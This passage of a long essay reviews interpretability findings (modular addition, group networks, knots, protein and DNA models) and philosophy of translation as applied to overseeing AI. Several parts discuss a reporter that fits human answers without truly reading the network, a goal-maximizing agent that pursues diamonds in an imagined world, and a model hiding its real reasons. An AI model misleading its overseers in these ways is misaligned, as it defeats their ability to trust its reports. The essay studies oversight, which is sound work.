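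$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

The last step gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely did this for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores.

For 60 + 70 with $k = 14$, each step of 1 is a turn of about 44.6°, so 60 lands at 156.1° and 70 at 242.1°. The first identity gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) ≈ 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. The number 17 also lands at 38.2°, so it scores 1. But 25 lands only 3.2° away and scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish it reliably from 17. The other four values of $k$ separate the two. If all five count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

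The researchers discovered this with a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies were strong in the first layer, and later layers made significant use of five of them. A sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing those five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

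This fact about the network was previously unknown, but it was described using very old mathematics, and nobody learned anything new about addition from it. The check was unusually thorough because people know the right answer for every pair of numbers and can remove any part of the network to see what happens.

Other networks seemed to add differently. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Zhong and colleagues found a second method, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and found that one network could contain both. McCracken and colleagues argue that both methods are versions of a more general one, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders from dividing a whole number below 91 by 7 and by 13 are enough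 to identify it. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10.

Since 113 is prime, it has no factors that would give such remainders. McCracken and colleagues propose that the network instead uses "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle at a given frequency. At $k = 14$, for example, 9, 17 and 25 are neighbours. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different neighbourhood, and only the right answer is in all of them. An approximate coset is a new concept, but anyone who understands remainders can learn it from a short definition.

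### Two accounts of the same networks

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended this work to groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The networks took two shuffles as input and had to output the single shuffle with the same effect as doing one after the other.

Mathematicians can represent each shuffle $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$, a square array of numbers, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

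$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. In one of the representations they found, the trace is one less than the number of cards that stay in place. It is 4 if $c$ is right, because undoing $c$ then leaves all five cards where they started, and at most 2 if $c$ is wrong. For addition with remainders, the matrices are rotations and the proposal reduces to the method that Nanda and colleagues found.

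The evidence for this was good. In the main network, the traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the 120 outputs. Using only that part of the output reduced the network's loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues also reported finding the matrices in the weights and their product in the activations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They too noticed that the activations were concentrated on particular representations. Then they plotted the inputs to one neuron and saw only a few distinct values, each shared by a whole set of shuffles. These sets were cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that move the bottom card to the top.

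A neuron can test whether two shuffles together move the bottom card to the top. The first shuffle moves the bottom card to some position, and the second brings a card from some position to the top. These two positions must match. In the example Stander and colleagues give, the second shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the position, and the first contributes the opposite. If both positions are 2, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. Any mismatch gives a nonzero total. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs further neurons with the signs reversed to detect those mismatches. Together, the neurons identify the combined shuffle by ruling out one placement after another.

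On this account, the network only needs to detect whether a total is zero, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value should not hurt performance. When Stander and colleagues made this change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both signs had no effect. The matrix account had not suggested the result with the absolute value.

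They could not find the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had described, except in the simplest case, where the matrix is a single number that shows whether a shuffle is odd or even. They also explained why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. A network that counts how many cosets the true answer shares with a candidate will produce scores that correlate with the trace, even if it never multiplies matrices.

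Both teams were looking for structures they already knew. Chughtai and colleagues had started from a Fourier account of addition and compared their networks with a list of representations. Stander and colleagues scored each neuron against every subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one, with its own cosets), of which there are 156 for five cards and 1,455 for six. Their search covered only subgroups, and it would have returned a best match even for a neuron that did something else.

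The matrix method also gives the right answer for any finite group with a suitable representation, whether or not networks use it. Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of it. Looking inside the networks may therefore have led them to a new algorithm that the networks had not learned.

### A reconciliation that covers half the networks

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. The matrices in a representation can also shuffle a small set of points in space. For four cards, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five cards, five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call such a set a $\rho$-set and found one neuron, or a group of similar neurons, for each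 pair of points. Neurons built this way have both properties the earlier teams had noticed.

The new concept also explained the puzzling fact that networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The first needs only five points, and so 25 neurons, while the second needs ten points and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by turning it into a proof about each network's accuracy. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network, then calculates how far the real one could differ from it. Suppose the idealised network scores the right answer 10 points ahead of any other. If the real network's lead can be at most 6 points smaller, it must also give the right answer. If the lead could be 12 points smaller, the program can't guarantee that the real network's answer is right, though it may well be.

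The $\rho$-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, and it took about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network, although this may be partly because the program made pessimistic assumptions where that explanation was vague. Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit and got results in the same direction as before, so those experiments were weaker evidence for cosets than they had seemed.

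A more recent theorem supports part of the original account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that each neuron almost surely settles on a single representation in an idealised form of training. The theorem covers networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU, so it does not explain the half that Wu and colleagues could not explain.

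The networks' activations were fully available from the start, and each account improved on the last because someone thought of a new structure to look for.

### A new quantity for knots

Mathematicians learned something about mathematics from a study of knots, whereas the work on groups mainly taught people about networks. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for a link between two ways of describing a knot. One is algebraic and includes a whole number called the signature, and the other is the geometry of the space around the knot. They successfully trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, although according to Google DeepMind (2021), existing theory had not suggested a connection.

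The team used attribution, which estimates how much each input affects the prediction, to find out what the network relied on. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), three measurements mattered most, and all described the cusp, the boundary of a very thin tube around the knot. Training a second network on only those three confirmed that they contained nearly all the relevant information.

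Marc Lackenby, one of the mathematicians on the team, then combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope. It is the real part of $\lambda/\mu$, where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are complex numbers that describe a loop along the knot and a loop around it. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) proves that, for a constant $c$ and every hyperbolic knot $K$,

$$\big|\,2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)\,\big| \le c\,\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{inj}(K)^{3}},$$

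where $\sigma$ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj, the injectivity radius, measures how narrow that space becomes. A slope of 8 therefore suggests a signature of about 4, with more leeway for knots that have a large volume or a narrow passage. An earlier conjecture had used the volume without the injectivity radius.

The discovery started with an unknown regularity among familiar quantities and led to a new concept, the natural slope, that made the regularity easy to state. It is also the best-checked case here, because the proof does not depend on how the network used the measurements. But attribution shows only which inputs matter. It did not extract the natural slope from the network's activations, so Lackenby had to work out how to combine the measurements himself.

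### Missing labels in a protein database

Biologists have applied sparse autoencoders to networks trained on proteins and DNA. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studied a small version of ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. It extracted 10,240 features from each of the model's six layers and compared them with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed database. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept well, while at most 46 neurons did. No features matched a concept well in a control model with shuffled weights.

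Some apparent errors were labels missing from the Swiss-Prot database. One feature responded to a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern that occurs in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for the remaining protein in InterPro, another database. A different feature pointed to a missing label for a protein-cutting domain, and InterPro confirmed that too.

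Both facts were unknown only to someone who relied on Swiss-Prot. Biologists had already recorded them elsewhere, so Simon and Zou could check them. A third feature suggested that some proteins have binding sites that no database listed for them. This would be a more valuable discovery, but nobody had yet tested it in a laboratory.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports a different kind of finding, with a better check. Some mutations switch off features that are active in the normal protein. The more positions at which a mutation did this, the more function the protein lost in laboratory tests, the results of which were not used in training. This pattern could help predict the effects of untested mutations. However, the researchers had already matched these features to known annotations.

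Interpretability work on the genome model Evo 2 has mostly rediscovered known biology. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the model's features correspond to known structures, such as the boundaries of the coding parts of genes and viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. ScienceBlog describes one feature that responds to the short sequences in which bacteria store a record of past viral infections. Evo 2 had apparently connected these sequences to viral DNA without any labels. Biologists already knew of this connection, so the result is evidence that the method can find real biology, but it isn't a new discovery about bacteria.

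### Fragment lengths and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Prima Mente make a more ambitious claim. Prima Mente built a model called Pleiades to read the fragments of DNA that circulate in blood. Pleiades could help distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it, and the two companies wanted to know how. They expected it to rely on methylation, a chemical marking on DNA that earlier research had linked to the disease.

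Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes found information about both methylation and fragment length in the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder then identified nine features that accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with length.

The researchers next built a much simpler classifier that did not use Pleiades. They started with seven measures of fragment length in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They trained the classifier on 81 people from one Oxford study and tested it on 25 from another, then did the same with other kinds of measurement.

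| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so fragment length probably carries some information about who had the disease. But the intervals overlap too much to show that length is a better guide than methylation. Goodfire also acknowledges that length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The combined classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease, which is some evidence that it was not simply detecting brain damage of any kind.

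If the result holds up, it is a previously unknown pattern that can be described with concepts researchers already knew. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths, and their work helped the team decide which measures to try. Pleiades gave the team a reason to try length first. Any laboratory with blood samples can now test the idea without trusting Pleiades or the autoencoder, which is an advantage over an explanation that only makes sense inside the model. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in natural science to come from analyzing the internals of such a model, but that claim is premature because the result rests on a test of 25 people.

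### Features that match nothing

These successes are a selected sample. Simon and Zou labelled fewer than 20% of the features in their study with Swiss-Prot concepts. They could spot the missing Nudix label because the feature already agreed with that label on other proteins. The same method cannot work for a feature that agrees with no label.

An unlabelled feature may already be known to biologists. One such feature responds to a type of helix that biologists have named but Swiss-Prot does not annotate. To describe more features, Simon and Zou gave Claude examples of proteins that activated each one. Predictions based on Claude's descriptions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the features' actual activity on other proteins. But Claude also saw database information about those proteins, so the result mainly shows that existing biological vocabulary covers more features than Swiss-Prot's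 labels do. The features Claude described badly could be noise or patterns that no biologist has noticed.

Experts tend to pursue the features they can partly recognise. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports previously uncharacterised amino acids that may make small antibodies more stable, alongside others already known to do so. It also says that interpreting each feature still depends heavily on manual work by experts. In the Alzheimer's study, all nine features happened to track something measurable with existing methods. If they had tracked nothing familiar, the researchers could not have built a simple classifier and probably would not have announced the result.

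We therefore cannot learn from the published cases how much these models represent that people have failed to recognise. Wu and colleagues knew that their explanation of the group networks was incomplete before they knew why, because their program failed on about half of the networks. When they looked more closely at those networks, they found specific departures from the explanation in many of them. That test requires a small network and a full table of correct answers, and biologists have neither for proteins.

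## Whether an alien concept can always be translated

When a feature in a protein model matches nothing biologists have named, a better tool might find the right description, but only if one exists. Long before anyone could look inside a neural network, philosophers argued about whether people can always translate between very different ways of thinking. AI researchers faced a version of this problem when they tried to give machines goals.

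### A goal stated in carbon atoms

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it seems to have an exact definition, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. A companion page, *Ontology identification*, explains how even this goal can fail. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The agent's world model represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The agent's goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others.

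The real world has no such basic objects, because atoms consist of nuclei and electrons, which physicists now describe with quantum fields. If an agent can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation for the results of quantum experiments is an enormous computer, built out of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera sees. The agent would try to make diamonds in the imaginary world around that computer and ignore the diamonds we care about. If the agent could switch to a model made of quantum fields, nothing in the new model would have type 6, so its goal would no longer refer to anything.

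Common sense suggests that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and the electrons around it. *Ontology identification* describes making an agent reinterpret its goal in this way as an unsolved problem. Common sense also leaves some cases open, such as carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. A definition written before anyone knew about neutrons can't settle whether it counts, and the answer may depend on why someone wanted diamonds.

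The same problem can arise even if the agent discovers no new physics. A realistic agent would use several models of the world, such as one with wings for designing aircraft and one with atoms for chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything about quarks, and anyone looking for "diamond" inside it would then have to start again. The Alignment Research Center describes this problem as closely related to its own central difficulty, how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

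### Four locations become five

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives one of the few worked proposals for translating a goal from one ontology to another. In its example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five locations.

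De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that converts each new location into probabilities over the old ones, and a second map $\psi$ that goes the other way. He wants each model to be able to stand in for the other. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be matrices that describe what the action $x$ does in the old and new models, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ describe what the agent sees at each location. Then the maps should satisfy

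$$\psi\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x, \qquad A_0\,\phi \approx A_1,$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. In words, translating a new location into the old model, moving there and translating back should give about the same result as moving in the new model.

A computer search found maps that came close. The best of ten runs matched each end with the corresponding end, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle location about evenly between the old second and third. The agent can value each new location by translating it and looking up the old value, which gives 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else. The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

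De Blanc was interested in goals, but an overseer could use the same kind of map to read a model's states. He says that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the two ends, which the agent can see, but in his figures the middle location comes back as itself only 28% of the time. An overseer who relied on $\phi$ would conclude that the agent was in either the second or the third of four locations, and would never learn that another location lay between them.

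De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the best match is good enough to use.

### Rabbits and stages of rabbits

Some philosophers doubt that there is always one correct map. Quine (1960), in *Translation and Meaning*, a chapter of *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist studying an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist then asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes when the speaker agrees. This can show that the sentence means roughly "There's a rabbit."

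Hearing a speaker say "gavagai" when rabbits are present can't show a linguist that the word refers to rabbits. It might refer to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to parts still attached to a rabbit, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. The linguist could ask "Is this the same gavagai as that one?", but would first need to know the local expression for "the same". One translation manual might render some expression as "is the same as", and another as "is a stage of the same animal as". The speaker's answers would then fit both manuals.

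Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences. He thought there was no fact about which manual was right, not just that the linguist could never be sure. The problem is smallest for sentences closely tied to what people can observe, and greatest for theoretical ones such as "Neutrinos lack mass". Philosophers still dispute the argument, and *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) mentions proposed counterexamples by Evans and Fodor.

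Quine was writing about people, so applying his argument to neural networks is an extrapolation. He deliberately ignored what happens inside the speaker's head because he wanted to study the usage a community shares. Interpretability researchers do look inside, which gives them evidence his linguist lacked. For example, an activation that stayed constant while a rabbit ran would be a better candidate for "rabbit" than for "stage of a rabbit". The two accounts of the networks that combine shuffles also looked equally good until experiments on the networks' internals distinguished them, so that was ordinary uncertainty, which more evidence could reduce.

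Looking inside would not have fully satisfied Quine. He accepted that a bilingual person might have a system of translation in their nerves, but replied that another bilingual could have an incompatible one and speak both languages in exactly the same way. Similarly, two explainers could contain consistent but incompatible schemes for turning activations into English, and examining the explainers would not show which scheme was correct.

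His advice to translators also creates a problem for an overseer who hopes to learn something new. He says we should be more suspicious of a translation the stranger the beliefs it attributes to people, because "banal messages are the breath of life" for a theory of translation. An explainer that followed this rule would favor readings that match what we already believe, and might reject a correct reading because it was surprising.

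### Choosing an interpretation that makes the answers true

Quine's rival translation manuals suggest another way training on human answers could go wrong. Training a reporter is in effect a search for an interpretation of the network under which the human answers are true. An interpretation may meet this condition even if it has little to do with what the network represents.

Suppose one number in the vault's predictor is 1 when the diamond is present and 0 when it is gone, and another is 1 when the lights are on and 0 when they are off. The training data has three scenes: an ordinary night, a perfectly disguised theft, and a theft in plain view after which the lights go out. People label the diamond "there", "there" and "gone", respectively. The diamond number is 1, 0, 0 and the lights number is 1, 1, 0. If the reporter maps "the diamond is there" to the lights number being 1, every human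 answer is true under that interpretation. The reporter then accurately reports part of the network's state under the wrong interpretation, without simulating a human or lying.

More scenes would soon rule out this particular accident. An unrelated number that is 0 or 1 at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the answers for 20 scenes. But a reporter can also combine numbers. A linear probe on an activation with 5,000 numbers can usually fit any set of answers to 5,000 scenes, so a perfect fit there would not be evidence of a real match.

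Even unlimited scenes would not rule out a reporter that works out what a person would say and then constructs an interpretation that makes it true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation. It doesn't guarantee that a reporter could build that interpretation from a particular network, but a large network has many parts to build it from. Such a reporter would give the same answers as a human simulator, even though everything it said would be true under its own interpretation.

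An overseer can also require the reporter to use a single, fairly simple interpretation for every question and scene, and require that interpretation to fit the way the network calculates. For example, if changing the lights number makes the predicted video go dark but leaves the diamond on its pedestal, that number does not represent the diamond. These constraints may still not be enough, because different things can have the same structure. Without its labels, a simple model of planets orbiting the sun could be mistaken for a model of electrons orbiting a nucleus.

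The history of a representation can help tell such cases apart. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and other people learned it from them. Researchers could similarly record when a representation appeared during training and which examples produced it. They could also train the reporter to copy how interpretability experts read small parts of a network, but it would then copy the experts' systematic mistakes too. These constraints would exclude many convenient interpretations, but nobody has shown that they leave only the right one.

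An answer can also be true under the intended interpretation and still leave out what matters. In 1763 nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a vault at the time held jadeite, and a network predicted that a chemical process would turn it into nephrite. The correct answer to "Will the jade still be there?" would be yes, even if the owner needed jadeite. A better reporter would check whether its answer depended on how someone might later define "jade" more precisely, and warn the owner if it did. It should not use "jade" to mean jadeite, because the owner would misunderstand its answers.

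### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that cases like jade were common when scientific theories changed. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he recalls that he and Feyerabend had each claimed that some terms of an old theory could not be defined in the vocabulary of a new one. They called this incommensurability. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993) traces how he narrowed the idea from a broad gap between scientific outlooks to a failure to translate particular groups of terms.

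Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, explains these failures with a rule about words for kinds of thing. Two kinds may not overlap unless one includes the other, so no dog is also a cat. Ptolemy's planets included the sun and the moon but not the earth, while Copernicus's included the earth but not the sun or the moon. The two groups overlap, but neither includes the other, so Kuhn thinks that "planets travel around the sun" cannot be stated with Ptolemy's word. In another example, which Kuhn borrows, French has several words for what a cat might sit on, but no single French sentence is true in exactly the situations where "the cat sat on the mat" is true.

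If Kuhn is right, coining a word for a machine's concept, as Hewitt and colleagues propose, won't always be enough. People who met a creature that was both a dog and a cat would have to redraw their categories, not just add a name for it. Doctors might have to do the same if a network grouped diseases in a way that cut across existing diagnoses.

But Kuhn thinks that people on one side of such a gap can still understand the other. Historians learn to read Ptolemy, and an English sentence can explain that his "planets" were the bodies that wander among the fixed stars. On Kuhn's view, this teaches the reader Ptolemy's term instead of translating it. The reader becomes bilingual and has to remember which language they are speaking. An overseer who learned a network's concept this way would have what they needed, though they might confuse colleagues who used the same word in the old sense.

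Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the more dramatic talk of alien ways of thinking makes no sense. He pointed out that Kuhn describes the science of the past very well in modern language. He also asked what could show that some activity was a language if we couldn't translate any of it. If someone from Saturn, whose language we understand, told us that he could translate Plutonian, which we can't, we would have to wonder whether we had correctly understood the Saturnian word for "translate".

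Davidson's main argument is that we can't work out what people mean without assuming a good deal about what they believe, or find out what they believe without knowing what they mean. We can start only by assuming that they are right about most things, which he calls charity. For example, if a friend with good eyesight sees a ketch and calls it a "yawl", another kind of two-masted boat, he is probably using the word differently rather than misjudging where the mast is. We can recognise such local differences because we agree on so much else. If we agreed on nothing, we could not tell that the other person had different concepts, or any concepts at all.

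This is somewhat reassuring for an overseer. It suggests that if anyone can clearly identify a difference between a network's concepts and ours, we share enough other concepts with the network to describe that difference. But Davidson's argument is about speakers and their beliefs, and a network can use a pattern whether or not anyone can interpret it as a belief. The network's results can show that the pattern is real. For example, AlphaZero's victories would be good evidence that it had learned something about chess even if nobody could translate any of its activations.

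Charity is also risky when the model may know more than its overseer. An interpreter who assumes that the network mostly agrees with people could repeat people's mistakes to them, as a human simulator does. Davidson does allow for errors that we can explain. An explainer could likewise be slower to assume agreement where the network has evidence that people lack, such as evidence of what happened behind a camera.

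### Hidden variables that every good model determines

Neither Quine nor Davidson gives an overseer a way to tell which concepts will translate. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) try to supply one, and they themselves apply it to humans and AI systems. They start from Quine's observation that two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures, and ask when one model's hidden variables must be a function of the other's.

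Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice explains them with a hidden variable $\Lambda$, such as the temperature of a gas. $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The first, called mediation, means that once we know $\Lambda$, neither observation gives us any more information about the other. The second, called redundancy, means that we can work out $\Lambda$ from either observation alone. Temperature nearly meets both if the observations are the detailed states of two well-separated regions of gas in a sealed container at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from either region, and once we know it, the motions in one region give us almost no information about those in the other.

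Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any hidden variable Bob might use that also meets the first condition. Alice's variable can be read from either observation, so it contains only information the two observations share, and all of that shared information has to pass through Bob's variable.

They also prove that no other kind of variable has this guarantee. Suppose Alice's hidden variable is the result of a fair coin toss, and the observations are reports from two witnesses who are each right 90% of the time and err independently. The coin explains why the reports tend to agree, so it meets the first condition. But one report leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, out of 1 bit, so it fails the second. Bob could use the first witness's report as his hidden variable. He would make the same predictions as Alice, but nobody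 could recover the coin toss from his variable.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the theorems' conclusions still hold approximately. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Seeing the second set of tosses leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. It follows that for anyone who knows the bias, this uncertainty is at most about 0.12 bits.

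For concepts like temperature, this is a real argument against the worry that there is nothing to translate. Any network that predicts the gas as well as we do, and whose variables account for the connection between the two regions, must contain enough information to determine the temperature. But the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function that computes the temperature from those variables may be. Wentworth and Lorell say that people would still have to do the hard work of matching words to natural latents.

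The assumption that the overseer and the network make the same predictions is a more serious limit here. They can disagree about other things, but the assumption fails for observations that the network predicts better. If a network's concept is a natural latent and the assumptions hold, the overseer's own variables already determine it. The explainer could still teach the overseer something, because they might never have noticed the concept, but the theorem doesn't cover concepts that depend on information the overseer doesn't have.

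Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the broader conjecture that many different kinds of mind in the same environment will come to use roughly the same concepts. *Natural Latents* gives some reasons to expect this. A natural latent is the least information that accounts for the connection between two observations, so a system with limited capacity has reason to represent it. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the things the words might refer to. Wentworth and Lorell add that networks seem to contain many concepts people can interpret, but this is weaker evidence because people are much more likely to notice concepts they already have.

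### Whether models are converging

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related, measurable claim called the platonic representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes it as the claim that models become more alike as they become more capable, even if their designs differ or one learns from images and the other from text. The idea is that they are all approaching the same statistical picture of the world.

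Much of the evidence comes from comparing neighbours. Researchers give two models the same $n$ items and find the $k$ items whose activations are closest to each item's in each model. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are these sets of neighbours for item $i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If six of a spaniel's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the spaniel contributes 0.6 to the score. With 1,000 items, unrelated models would score about 0.01. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare similarities between all pairs of items.

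Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenged this evidence. Larger models and models with more layers can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they represent. For example, two 40-layer models have 1,600 pairs of layers, and the best score among so many pairs will be high partly by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this using the scores they got after shuffling which items corresponded. The trend with model size largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures but remained for neighbour-based measures. Larger models were more alike in which items they represented as close together, but not in how close those items were.

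Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the correction itself may have removed the global trend, because of how it treats the best score across layers. They consider global convergence an open question.

Some of the similarity between models may have little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones (CKA of 0.864 against 0.612). Trained models were most alike in how they processed the input, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging on.

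*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the philosophical objection that similarity between two representations doesn't determine what either represents, so it alone can't show that both describe the same underlying reality. Language models might agree, for example, because they learned from much of the same human writing.

Models may also agree with each other on concepts that people don't share. If several models surpassed people and learned the same new concept, that would suggest the concept was useful, but it wouldn't make the concept any easier for an overseer to understand. A high average score for agreement between models could come mostly from ordinary things, such as spaniels, that people already have words for.

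### What can be said and what can be used

Even a correct translation may be useless. The diamond-making agent could describe quantum physics in terms of indivisible atoms by describing a computer, made of such atoms, that simulates quantum physics. Likewise, any language that lets people define new terms can state whatever a computer can calculate, but the statement may be too long for anyone to use, as a network's parameters are.

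Suppose a clinic makes 20 yes-or-no measurements on each patient. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of results, and a network classifies each as high or low risk. If the network classifies a patient as high risk when at least three of the first five results are positive, a doctor can learn the rule from one sentence and apply it to any patient.

Now suppose the high-risk combinations follow no pattern. The doctor would need a list with one bit for each combination. A writer who chooses freely from 4,096 words conveys 12 bits with each word, so the list would take about 87,000 words, the length of a novel. A cleverer description would rarely be much shorter, because there are far fewer short descriptions than ways to sort the combinations. Fewer than one in 500 of those ways can have a description at least ten bits shorter than the full list.

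A trained network is more likely to fall somewhere between these extremes. If it has 10,000 parameters of 8 bits each, they define its category in 80,000 bits, or about 6,700 words. That is far shorter than the list, so the network uses a real pattern. But the description would be thousands of coefficients, which no doctor could apply at a bedside. The one-sentence rule might agree with the network on 97% of combinations, but it would still be wrong about more than 31,000 of them, and perhaps identifying those would take a description almost as long as the network's own parameters.

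New words could shorten the description, as "house" replaces a longer description of a building. But they would help only if the network's category divided into ideas that a doctor could learn separately, and it may not.

People can also learn a concept from examples without reading a definition, as the grandmasters may have done with AlphaZero's chess puzzles. This works only if the learner tends to generalise from the examples as the network does. A doctor who saw 1,000 cases might pick up the rule about the first five results without being told it. If the category had no pattern, the doctor would learn nothing from those cases about the other 1,047,576 cases.

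## Using a report that the overseer cannot check

An overseer can understand a report and still not know whether to believe it. Suppose an AI system that runs a city's waterworks recommends stopping the main pump for a week. The engineers can find nothing wrong with the pump, but an explainer reports that the system predicts the pump's seal will fail within days. Nobody can inspect the seal without stopping the pump.

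The explainer may have misread the model, or the model may be wrong about the seal. An engineer who suspects the model of hiding its real reasons only needs to rule out a misreading, but one who wants to know whether the seal will fail has to rule out both errors. Most of the available checks only help with misreadings.

### Changing what the explainer reported

The engineers could try steering. They would replace the part of the activation that the explainer read as "failing seal" with the corresponding part for a sound seal, then check whether the model still recommends stopping the pump. If the model no longer does, it was probably relying on something in that part of the activation.

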